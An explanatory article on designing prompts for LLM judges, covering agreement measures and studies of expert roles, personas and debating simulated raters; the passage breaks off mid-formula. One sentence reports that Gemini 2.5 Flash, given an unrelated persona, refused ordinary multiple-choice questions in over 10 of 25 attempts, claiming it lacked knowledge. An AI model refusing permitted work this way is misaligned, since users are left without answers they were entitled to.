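# Prompt design for LLM judges: role assignment, task decomposition and metaprompting

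## What is an LLM judge, and how is its agreement with people measured?

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that grades text. A user gives it an instruction and one or more texts, such as essays, summaries or chatbot replies, and it returns a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two texts. The texts usually come from other language models. Developers use judges to compare models, filter training data and provide the scores a model learns from. Some researchers call the judge an "autograder" or an "evaluator".

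The instruction is the judge's prompt, and it is easy to change. Role assignment tells the model who it is, such as an experienced examiner. Task decomposition divides the grading into smaller judgements. Metaprompting has a language model write or revise the prompt. All three are plausible ways to improve a judge. They help if the judge's verdicts then match those of human graders more closely, so most of the rest of this section explains how to measure that match.

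People use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive and the older automatic measures are crude. BLEU and ROUGE, the best known of these measures, count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference answer, so a good answer in different words scores badly. A RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), reports that its best judge needed less than a thousandth of the time and money that nonexpert human graders did.

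The practice spread in 2023, although Microsoft's search engine Bing had used language models, alongside expert labellers, for most of its offline quality measurement since late 2022. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the method its name and its standard evidence in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-turn questions (MT-Bench), collected answers from six chatbots, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, say which of two answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time on the first turn, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. That June, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) added a GPT-4-graded MT-Bench score to a widely read ranking of chatbots, and Zheng and colleagues presented the study at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the same year. *What Are We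 Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) tracked the use of LLM judges in 3,334 conference papers on text generation. Fewer than 1% of the papers used one before 2023, but 46% did in 2025, when the share using human evaluation had fallen to 43%.

### The parts of a judge prompt

The table takes apart a short invented prompt for grading a history answer. Read down the middle column, it is the whole prompt.

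| Part | Text | Designs that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You are an experienced history teacher. | Role assignment, metaprompting |
| Task | Grade the student's answer to the question below. | Metaprompting |
| Rubric | 2 = names a cause of the war and explains how it led to war. 1 = names a cause without explaining it. 0 = names no cause. | Decomposition, metaprompting |
| Material to grade | Question: [question]. Answer: [answer]. | None |
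| Steps | First find any cause the answer names. Then check whether the answer explains it. Then choose the score. | Decomposition, metaprompting |
| Examples | "It began because of the alliances" scores 1. | Metaprompting |
| Output format | Return only the score, as a whole number. | Decomposition, metaprompting |

Role assignment changes one line of the judge's prompt. Task decomposition changes more, because a designer who wants several small judgements must rewrite the rubric, the steps and the output format, and may split the prompt into several calls to the model. Metaprompting can change any part of the prompt except the material being judged.

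In practice, prompts leave out some parts. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate a document's relevance to a search query from 0 to 2. They could switch some parts of the prompt on and off, including an opening line that told the model it was a search quality rater. The prompt had no examples because the documents were too long to fit even one comfortably. The material can also include something the judge would otherwise have to work out. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths problems, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

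### Scoring one text or comparing two

The history prompt is pointwise, meaning the judge scores one answer without comparing it to another. In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie.

Pairwise judging suits small differences, which a coarse scale can miss. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of chatbots compared. Six chatbots make 15 pairs per question, and fifty make 1,225. The order of the answers can also change the verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed each judge the same two answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict for only 65% of pairs, and Claude-v1 for 24%. The test was deliberately hard, since both answers came from the same model and even people sometimes could not tell them apart. Their remedy was to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and count a win only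 when both verdicts matched.

Pointwise judging avoids the order problem and needs one call per text. It is also the only choice when there is no second answer to compare, or when the user needs to know how good a text is, not just whether it beat another. However, Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Like most experiments on prompt design for rubrics, the study by Dev and colleagues covers only pointwise grading.

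### Measures of agreement

Suppose a judge and a human grader each pass or fail the same 100 answers.

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the human give the same verdict, here (60 + 20) / 100 = 0.80. It is simple to understand but easily inflated. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with this human 65% of the time. Raw agreement also depends on how many verdicts are available. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time, but only 66% when ties counted as a third option. Agreement between humans fell from 81% to 63%. Random guessing would yield 50% agreement with two options and 33% with three.

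Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of how closely judges match human graders, gives the usual formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if two graders passed answers at the same rates as the judge and the human but ignored the content. The judge passes 75% and the human 65%, so by chance they would both pass an answer 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.4875 of the time and both fail one 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.0875 of the time. Pₑ is the sum, 0.575, and κ is (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575), or about 0.53. This means the judge and the human reach a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. For the judge that passes everything, κ is 0.

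κ has a quirk of its own. Let the raw agreement stay at 0.80 but make failures rare, with 78 answers that both pass, 2 that both fail and 10 errors in each direction. Chance agreement rises to 0.79 and κ falls to about 0.05. A κ from one set of answers is therefore a poor guide to a κ from another, and the useful comparison is with two humans on the same material. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark on which a judge labels violations in model responses, has both: 86.7% raw agreement and κ 0.71 between judge and humans, against 88.9% and 0.76 between humans.

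Krippendorff's alpha (α) also measures agreement corrected for chance, but it works with more than two graders, so *Tiny Moves* (2026) uses it for a panel of two people and a model. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. As with κ, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than that. The ordinal form of α treats scores of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5, whereas plain κ counts both equally.

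Rank correlation, usually Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ, measures whether the judge and the human put the texts in the same order. That is enough for picking the best of several models, but it doesn't show whether the scores themselves match. If a human gives five essays 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though the judge scored every essay one point higher. *Judge's Verdict* therefore uses correlation (Pearson's, which also ignores such a shift) only as a first filter and then tests κ.

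For numerical scores, normalised mean absolute error is the average difference between the judge's and the human's scores, ignoring sign, divided by the width of the scale. On a 1–6 scale, which is five points wide, an average difference of 0.6 points gives 0.6 / 5 = 0.12. Lower is better, and dividing by the width makes different scales comparable. The sign is ignored because errors in opposite directions would otherwise cancel out. A judge that scores half the essays a point too high and the other half a point too low has an average signed error (its bias) of zero. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) reports a mild case of this in rating the sentiment of sentences, where two older word-based classifiers had slightly less bias on average than the LLM judges but larger errors on individual sentences.

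Two further measures apply to pass-or-fail verdicts. Balanced accuracy treats the human label as correct and averages the judge's accuracy on the passes and its accuracy on the fails. In the table, the judge correctly passes 60 of 65 good answers (0.92) and correctly fails 20 of 35 bad ones (0.57), so its balanced accuracy is 0.75. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure because passes and fails are rarely equally common, and a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 0.50 whatever the proportion of passes to fails.

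Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes something that should fail. Here that is 15 / 20, or 0.75. Leniency measures the direction of the errors, not their number, so a judge with a single error has a leniency of either 0 or 1. It can distinguish judges with similar accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models check answers to hard exam questions, and every combination of model and prompt was between 92.7% and 98.3% accurate. Yet on a subset of 124 answers where nearly all the combinations agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by failing correct answers and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by passing wrong ones. The correct labels came largely from a majority vote of the same judges, which inflates the accuracy figures, but errors in the labels are unlikely to explain such a stark contrast.

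### When people disagree with each other

All these measures use human verdicts as the standard, and those verdicts vary. Thomas and colleagues computed a κ of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors who had labelled the same search results. They also cite a study in which assessors who saw a document a second time gave it the same label only 52% of the time.

Suppose each human grader departs from the common view on one answer in ten, at random. Two graders then agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pass-or-fail verdicts. A judge that always gave the common view would agree with any one grader on only 90%, but that is still more than the graders agree with each other, because the judge's verdicts don't vary at random. The MT-Bench result, 85% against 81%, is roughly what a judge that follows majority opinion fairly well would produce, and Zheng and colleagues interpret it the same way.

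Researchers often pool several ratings into one label, by median or majority, which can also bias the comparison with humans in the judge's favor. Pooling removes much of the individual noise from the label used to score the judge, while the human–human figure still compares one noisy rater with another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this on three software-engineering benchmarks by scoring each human rater against the median of the others. On code readability, the judge, Mistral Large, had an α of 0.28 with the pooled label, compared with 0.23 among the human raters and 0.40 for the held-out human. In all nine of the study's comparisons, the best judge from the original research scored below the held-out human, by between 0.03 and 0.30, though the readability gap was within sampling error.

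In the same study, He and colleagues explain why judges can seem to excel on items that people dispute. GPT-4-turbo beat the human baseline by 0.43 on code summaries whose content all three raters had scored differently. They then put a human rater in the judge's place and counted a summary as disputed when the other two raters disagreed. The human "judge" led by 0.48 on Java code and 0.39 on Python. Choosing items on which certain raters disagree guarantees that those raters will look bad and any outsider will look good. The newer models Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 brought no consistent gain over the older judges, although they ran on prompts that researchers had chosen for those older models.

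A judge's measured agreement with people can change a lot depending on the human standard used. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found raw agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96 in 13 studies. One judge in the review scored 0.83 when it had to match at least one expert and 0.51 when it had to match the majority.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many items have no single correct label. A rater who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible for a comment must still choose one, and people and models may break such ties differently. Agreement then partly measures tie-breaking habits. In the paper's experiment, five commercial models rated the toxicity of comments, and the model that looked best by the usual method performed up to 34% worse than the one that would have been picked after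 allowing for such ties. A new prompt wording might therefore raise agreement only by making the judge more likely to pick the label people choose when they are unsure.

### What a fair comparison of two prompts needs

A gain can be credited to a prompt only if everything else stays the same, starting with the model. If the prompt and the model both change, the gain can't be attributed to either one. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, a 2026 experiment that crossed three models with 27 prompt designs on undergraduate essays, found that sensitivity to the prompt differs by model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff likewise found that the choice of model shifted verdicts more than any other choice on their exam-answer task, and that five different models took first place on sentiment depending on the prompt and scale.

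Two prompts should also be compared on the same items and human labels. On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70% when the two chatbots were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was far stronger, so an easier set of pairs would raise any prompt's score. Using the same items also makes small differences easier to detect, because both prompts are tested on the same hard cases. The set must still be large enough to limit sampling error. With the 100 answers in the table, that error alone means the true κ could be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.71, given the measured value of 0.53.

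The final score should come from a held-out test set, meaning labelled items that were not used to write or choose the prompt. If someone tries thirty prompts and reports the best score, that score is partly luck. Thomas and colleagues tested for this by splitting their 3,000 labels in half at random, picking the best of 32 prompt designs on one half and scoring it on the other. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the chosen prompt beat the plainest one every time. This result is reassuring for a set of 3,000 labels, but much less so for the few dozen that many teams use to tune a judge.

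Finally, the difference between two prompt designs has to exceed what rewording alone produces. When Thomas and colleagues paraphrased a single prompt 42 times, κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, so a test that uses one wording of each design may compare only the wordings. Testing several wordings of each would be better, but few experiments do.

Many papers that use an LLM judge do not check it against people. Yang and colleagues analysed 3,334 papers and found that 679 used an LLM judge, of which 254 (37%) explicitly compared it with human verdicts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's figure of under 8% is the share of all the papers, including those with no judge. Another 179 papers used both a judge and human graders but reported no comparison, although about three quarters of them had measured at least one quality both ways. These shares are approximate because Yang and colleagues used a language model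 to do the counting, and it matched human readers on 89% of a 90-paper sample.

When papers compared LLM judges with people, agreement depended on what the judge was grading. In a manual review of 70 papers, judges correlated moderately well with humans on overall quality, but the median correlation for fluency and for coherence was around 0.4 or lower. A judge has to grade narrow criteria like these when a designer splits one overall score into several.

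## Does giving the judge an expert role improve agreement?

Giving the judge an expert role usually doesn't improve agreement much, and sometimes makes it worse. Few researchers have compared the same judge prompt with and without an expert role. In the most thorough test, the role slightly lowered agreement with human graders. The other tests showed small gains or mixed results.

### From a job title to a biography

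The simplest expert role is a job title, such as "you are a search quality rater". Designers often add praise ("a world-class expert") or a line about what the expert knows. Adding a career, a specialism, a way of speaking or a name turns the role into a persona. Most designers invent these details, but *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used personas based on two real experts' doctoral work. A persona can also include a temperament or a viewpoint, but these are meant more to change the judge's opinions than to add expertise.

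Assigning a role is common advice. *Principled Personas* (2025) cites a popular Reddit post from June 2023 that recommended "Act as a {role}", and *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, lists similar advice from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The usual argument is that a model has learned from both careful and careless writing on most subjects, and an expert title may steer it toward the careful kind.

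A more specific argument for giving a judge a role is that the role's title can substitute for detailed guidelines. Thomas and colleagues chose "search quality rater" because Google uses that phrase in the guidelines it gives its human raters. Those guidelines run to more than 170 pages and are widely discussed online. If GPT-4 learned them in training, the title alone might lead it to apply them. This only helps if the human labels follow the same guidelines, but the assessors whose labels Thomas and colleagues used had different instructions, which asked them to imagine writing a report on the topic.

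### One sentence, switched on and off

Thomas and colleagues ran the experiment in 2023 with an in-house version of GPT-4. They drew 3,000 query–document pairs from TREC-Robust, a 2004 collection of search topics and documents with relevance labels from trained assessors. There were 1,000 pairs from each of three grades (not relevant, relevant and highly relevant). Some of the older topics had only yes-or-no labels, so the team merged the two relevant grades before computing κ.

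They then switched five parts of the prompt on and off in every combination, producing 32 templates. For the query "hubble telescope achievements", for example, the description restated the request as achievements since the launch, and the narrative ruled out pages only about the telescope's faults and repairs.

| Feature | What it adds to the prompt | Average change in κ |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a search quality rater evaluating the relevance of web pages" | −0.04 |
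| Multiple judges | A request to simulate five raters and give a score from each | −0.13 |
| Description | A restatement of what the searcher wants | +0.01 |
| Narrative | An account of which documents count as relevant | +0.06 |
| Aspects | Scores for topicality and trustworthiness before the overall score | +0.21 |

The 32 templates form 16 pairs that differ only in the role line. Adding the role lowered κ in 15 of them, though Thomas and colleagues had expected it to help. The exception was the pair with all four other features, where κ rose from 0.50 to 0.51. Adding the role alone to the bare prompt lowered κ from 0.38 to 0.32. The best template, which had the description, the narrative and the aspects but no role, scored 0.64, and adding the role lowered its score to 0.61.

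Combining a role with multiple judges gave a κ of 0.20, the lowest of all 32 templates. This doesn't support the paper's claim that the two improve κ when used together.

The two aspects, topicality and trustworthiness, helped far more than anything else, even though the prompt never defined them. Thomas and colleagues suspect that the gain came from working in steps rather than from the particular aspects. The narrative helped a little by giving the judge some information about what this searcher wanted, which a job title cannot provide.

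Rewording the prompt affected agreement more than assigning a role did. Among the 42 paraphrases of the best template described earlier, the gap in κ between the best and the worst was more than five times the average effect of the role. The best paraphrase replaced the definitions of the grades with "0 = no match, 1 = some match, 2 = great match", and it isn't obvious from reading the prompts why it did better. The spread wasn't just sampling noise. In the same split-half test that Thomas and colleagues ran on the 32 templates, the chosen paraphrase beat the original wording 989 times out of 1,000.

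The drop of 0.04 is well outside the sampling error of about 0.005, so the experiment is good evidence that this role sentence didn't help GPT-4 on this task. It is much weaker evidence about expert roles in general, because all 16 comparisons used the same sentence. "You are an experienced librarian" might have done better or worse, and so might the same title in a different sentence.

### Does the result hold for newer models?

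Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the role test on models from 2025 and 2026. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of overrating by relevance judges, lists personas among the prompt variations it leaves for future work. Its experiments use UMBRELA, an open-source reproduction of Thomas and colleagues' approach, built around the description, narrative and aspects.

The comparison is worth repeating on current models. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) kept the UMBRELA prompt fixed and changed only the model version. On search results from 2019, GPT-4o Mini gave exactly the human grade, on a scale of 0 to 3, for 55.8% of passages, while its successor GPT-5 Mini did so for 35.6%. For Gemini Flash Lite, the share rose from 45.1% in version 2.5 to 54.1% in version 3.5. If a model update can change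 agreement this much with the same prompt, a κ difference of 0.04 on the GPT-4 of 2023 is weak evidence of how a role would affect a judge today.

The closest modern experiment, Zhang and Li's *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026), varied the politeness of the prompt. It put the same rubric inside wrappers that ranged from rude ("Don't waste my time with explanations") to extremely deferential, with three paraphrases at each of five levels. Like a job title, this wording adds nothing about what counts as relevant. Eight judges graded query–passage pairs, and for six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, neither extreme moved κ by more than 0.023 from the neutral wording. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, κ rose by about 0.05 at both extremes. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, it fell by about 0.05 at the deferential extreme, but only because one paraphrase lowered it from 0.45 to 0.27.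 The other two paraphrases at that level caused no such drop.

Zhang and Li suggest that a prompt's tone can change κ by making the judge stricter or more generous, and the same may be true of roles. With neutral wording, DeepSeek graded about half a grade higher than the human assessors on average. Both rude and very polite wording made it stricter. This brought its grades closer to the assessors' and raised κ, although the judge need not have become better at telling good passages from bad ones. If the assessors had been more generous than DeepSeek, the same change would have lowered κ. Across seven judges, κ tended to rise when a wording brought the judge's average grade closer to the human average (a rank correlation of −0.68 between the change in that gap and the change in κ). Ranking quality hardly changed, with a largest average change of 0.011 on nDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of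 how well the top ten results are ordered.

The evidence for this is correlational, and the rude wrappers changed more than tone because they also discouraged explanation. Still, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar pattern. More detailed prompts rarely changed how accurately judges checked exam answers but cut their leniency by 28.9 percentage points.

A change in strictness also fits some of the numbers from Thomas and colleagues. Besides κ, they report how often the judge put two documents in the same order as the human labels did, which depends much less on strictness. When the prompt already included the description, aspects and multiple judges, adding the role lowered κ from 0.42 to 0.34 but left this ordering score at 0.80. On the bare prompt, however, the ordering score also fell, from 0.73 to 0.71. A change in strictness could therefore explain part of the role's effect, but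 probably not all of it.

A longer persona doesn't seem to override the model's labelling tendencies either. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each labelled 825 utterances three times, once as each of two experts and once with no persona. Agreement (κ) was about 0.68 to 0.90 between runs of the same model with different personas, but only about 0.48 to 0.64 between different models with the same persona. GPT-4o's labels under the two expert personas differed on 110 utterances (13%), but matched the experts' consensus almost equally often (40.2% and 41.3%).

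### What the wording of a role changes

*How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested 600 roles, because one sentence can't represent them all. An earlier study had compared a single role, "You are RankGPT", with no role and found a gain. Wang and colleagues used a template that described a search assistant ranking passages by relevance, with gaps for an adjective, a modal verb and an adverb. Ten positive adjectives, three modal verbs and ten positive adverbs gave 300 positive roles, such as a reliable assistant that will rank passages carefully. Replacing the positive words with ten negative adjectives and ten negative adverbs gave 300 negative roles, such as a clumsy assistant that will rank them poorly.

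Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ranked passages in two ways. In the pointwise version, it judged whether each passage was relevant, and the probability of "Yes" determined the passage's rank. In the pairwise version, it compared two passages at a time. With negative roles, nDCG@10 on the 2019 search data ranged from 0.094 to 0.555 depending on which three words were used. Positive roles gave much more consistent results.

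In pointwise ranking, positive roles performed better than the no-role baseline and negative roles performed worse, as expected. The results were less consistent in pairwise ranking, where most positive roles beat the baseline but some fell below it. Some negative roles also beat the baseline, and a few did as well as positive roles or better. A designer who chose a pairwise role because it sounded competent could therefore get a worse ranking than with no role.

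The gains were also much smaller than the losses. When the model reordered the top ten results from a conventional search method, positive roles raised nDCG@10 from 0.647 to 0.668 in the pointwise version and from 0.638 to 0.656 in the pairwise one. Negative roles cut it to 0.467 and 0.410. Few people would tell a judge that it is hopeless, so the small gains matter more in practice. These gains conflict with the result from Thomas and colleagues, but the model was far smaller and its task was to order passages, not to match human grades.

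Wang and colleagues then looked for the role's effect inside the model, using a method called activation patching. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and at each layer it computes a set of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word. Patching copies some of these numbers from one run into another:

1. Run the model with a positive role, such as "You are a capable search assistant", and save the activations.
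2. Run it on the same query and document with a negative role, such as "You are an unreliable search assistant", and record how the answer changes.
3. Repeat the second run, but at one layer and one part of the prompt replace the activations with the saved ones. If the answer moves back toward that of the first run, that place carries information about the role.

To measure the movement, take the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No", and call the difference D. For a relevant document, the share of the effect that patching restores is:

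recovery = (D patched − D negative) / (D positive − D negative)

If D is 4 with the positive role, −2 with the negative role and 1 after patching, recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. The patched place therefore accounts for half of the difference in D between the two roles.

In the early layers, patching the words of the role restored the answer. In the middle layers, some of the information had reached the task instruction, and in the later layers it had moved to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Patching the query or the document made almost no difference at any layer, even when their order was swapped. Two other models of similar size showed a similar pattern, with slightly more interaction in pairwise ranking.

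So the role seems to have changed how the model answered far more than how it processed the document. In another test that supports this, Wang and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between parts of the prompt) that mattered most at the end of the prompt. This raised pointwise nDCG@10 under a negative role from 0.467 to 0.637, close to the 0.647 the model scored with no role.

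That would fit the idea that a role mostly shifts a judge's general tendency to say yes or no. But the experiment compared good roles with bad ones rather than with no role, and all three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may make them unusually easy to influence. In *SLMJury* (2026), a "strict" persona lowered the accuracy of the small judge Phi-4-mini by 12 points, while personas hardly affected strong judges. The roles in Wang and colleagues' template also didn't name a field of expertise. "You are a dietitian" might affect how a model reads a meal plan in a way that "you are a reliable search assistant" does not.

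### Judging like a dietitian or a psychologist

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) tested roles of that kind in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 questions that a client might ask about diet and 25 about mental health, and collected an answer to each from GPT-4o and from GPT-3.5-turbo. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer overall and answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was clearer. GPT-4 judged the same pairs twice, once with a general prompt and once with an instruction to act as an expert dietitian or clinical psychologist.

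The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with the experts. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Question | Dietetics, general | Dietetics, expert role | Mental health, general | Mental health, expert role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better overall | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
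| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

Overall agreement rose by four points in both fields, which is only one of the 25 questions in each. Szymanski and colleagues take this as a sign that personas can help. Even with the role, GPT-4 agreed with the experts less often than the experts agreed with one another (75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health).

The results on the narrower questions are inconclusive. Agreement rose in four of the ten comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in three. Each percentage is based on only about ten questions, so even the fall in agreement on clarity from 70% to 40% is a difference of about three verdicts.

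That fall has a plausible cause. The experts explained that they liked short answers in simple language because too much information can overwhelm a client. GPT-4 tended to treat the more detailed answer as the clearer one, and a psychologist role could strengthen that tendency if it led the judge to favor thorough, clinical writing. But clarity agreement in dietetics rose from 55% to 60%, and with so few questions, chance could explain both changes.

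### Expert personas outside grading

Researchers have tested expert personas much more on exam questions, which have known answers, than on judging. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (a separate paper from the MT-Bench study), tested 162 roles, from lawyer to mother, on open models with 2,410 multiple-choice questions. No role did significantly better than having none, and some did harm. A role matched to the subject, such as a lawyer for a law question, beat a mismatched one by only 0.4 percentage points.

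For any question, at least one role usually produced the right answer, so always choosing the right role would have raised accuracy a great deal. But with 162 roles each answering a multiple-choice question, some will probably be right by luck, and the methods that Zheng, Pei and colleagues built to choose the role did little or no better than picking one at random.

Basil and colleagues repeated the test on six later models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with harder questions and 25 attempts at each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, no expert persona reliably helped any model. The one significant gain came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which looks like a fluke. On MMLU-Pro, which included law and engineering questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash improved with all five expert personas, by about nine percentage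 points with the engineer persona, but none of the other five models improved significantly. When given expertise in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in more than 10 of every 25 attempts, usually on the grounds that it lacked the right knowledge.

Personas have a clearer effect on how models write. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without expert roles, and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the answers out of 5. A general expert role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72. The average barely changed, from 4.39 to 4.37. Roles helped slightly when people wanted advice and hurt when they wanted a concept explained. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) found similarly mixed results across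 six models. Long expert personas improved results in five of eight categories of open-ended question, including writing and role-play, but every version lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions, though shorter personas lowered it less.

How much of this applies to a judge depends on the judge's task. If the judge has to know whether an answer is correct, the exam results are a fairly good guide, because a role that doesn't help a model answer a chemistry question is unlikely to help it spot the mistake in someone else's answer. Choosing between given options is also closer to pairwise judging than writing is. The gains in depth matter little for a judge that returns only a score.

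The exam results are less informative about a judge that must match a particular group's standards. Two competent people can disagree about how much detail a patient needs, and a role could in principle indicate whose view the judge should take. This is the best remaining argument for an expert role, especially when the prompt has no detailed rubric. So far, the evidence for it is one extra question out of 25 in each of two fields, and the attempt to invoke Google's guidelines with a job title failed. A designer who knows the group's standards can also put them in the rubric, for example by asking for short answers in plain language if psychologists want them.

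## What happens when the judge plays several raters or a particular person?

When one model plays several raters, its agreement with people usually rises a little, but much less than it would with the same number of separate raters. Having the model play a particular kind of person often mainly changes how strictly it grades.

Designers have a judge play several raters or a particular person for three purposes besides expertise. Averaging the verdicts of several simulated raters might cancel out the random errors in a single verdict, but only if the raters make different errors. Raters with different concerns might notice different faults in a text. A persona might stand in for people whose ratings are hard to collect, such as older patients.

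### Judges that debate

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, had copies of one model discuss two answers before choosing between them. The standard version has two debaters and two rounds:

1. Both debaters receive the same question, answers and instructions, but each has its own role, such as a critic, a psychologist or a scientist.
2. The first debater comments on the answers and scores them from 1 to 10.
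3. The second debater reads those comments and adds its own.
4. They repeat this once, each with the discussion so far in its prompt.
5. A program takes the majority verdict, or the average if the task calls for scores. The debaters don't have to agree.

The test used 80 questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from the smaller model Vicuna-13B. Accuracy is how often the judge matched the majority of three human annotators.

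| Model | Setup | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | One judge | 53.8% | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT | Two debaters, same role | 53.8% | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT | Two debaters, different roles | 60.0% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 | One judge | 61.3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | Two debaters, different roles | 63.8% | 0.40 |

In the same-role test, both debaters were "an Annotator", and the discussion brought no gain. Chan and colleagues conclude that different roles are essential. The discussion probably didn't help because they ran the model at temperature zero, so two copies with the same role would start from nearly the same reading. But no condition had different roles vote without talking, so the discussion itself may be unnecessary.

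The gains are also small, at five questions for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4. On a second task, rating 360 chatbot replies, debate raised GPT-4's average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.658 to 0.684 but lowered it on one of the four criteria, groundedness, from 0.774 to 0.722. More rounds of discussion didn't help, and accuracy on the 80 questions peaked with three or four roles. A later system, *PersonaArena* (2026), had different models debate and reached a correlation of 0.683 with human ratings, compared with 0.669 for the better of its two single judges.

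Some of the roles had little to do with the task. The "General Public" debater was "looking for updates on the investigation", although the questions covered topics such as coping with stress. If roles like that helped, they probably did so by making the copies differ, not by adding a useful point of view.

### Readers invented for each article

The investigation came from an earlier method for grading news summaries, where the role made more sense. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation*, had GPT-3 compare each summary with a reference summary from the viewpoint of seven readers:

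1. The researchers write three fixed roles: a member of the public, a critic who checks the writing, and a news author who checks the summary against the article.
2. The model reads the article and lists likely readers, once by occupation and once by how much they know about the events. For a story about a missing woman, its lists included politicians, police, her family and residents of Nevada.
3. A program groups similar readers and keeps one from each group, which leaves four.
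4. A single prompt asks the model to give a reason and a vote for each of the seven readers.
5. The score is the sum of the votes for the summary, each weighted by how probable the model found the words of its own answer.

Across three datasets, the scores had an average correlation of 0.761 with human judgements, compared with 0.636 when GPT-3 just picked the better summary. The correlation fell to 0.683 without the fixed roles and to 0.705 without the generated roles.

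Both kinds of role therefore seem to contribute, but the comparison gives the method an advantage. Seven weighted votes give a finer score than a single choice, and a finer score can correlate better with human ratings even if the roles add nothing. Wu and colleagues also kept only the best and worst summaries of each article, which are easier to tell apart than typical ones. They didn't test seven voters who all share one role, the control that showed no gain in *ChatEval*.

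### Why simulated raters are not independent

Putting all seven readers in one call costs less than making a separate call for each, but their votes are then not independent. A language model generates each word based on the text before it, so the first reader's vote and reasons can influence the second reader's vote. This may be one reason why asking GPT-4 to simulate five raters lowered κ by 0.13 in the search experiment by Thomas and colleagues.

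Separate calls remove this influence, but they didn't improve the correlation Wu and colleagues measured, which was 0.753 with separate calls and 0.761 with a single call. The votes still come from the same model reading the same text, so if it misses a factual error when playing a critic, it will probably miss it when playing a member of the public too.

A formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. For k raters whose errors have an average correlation of r:

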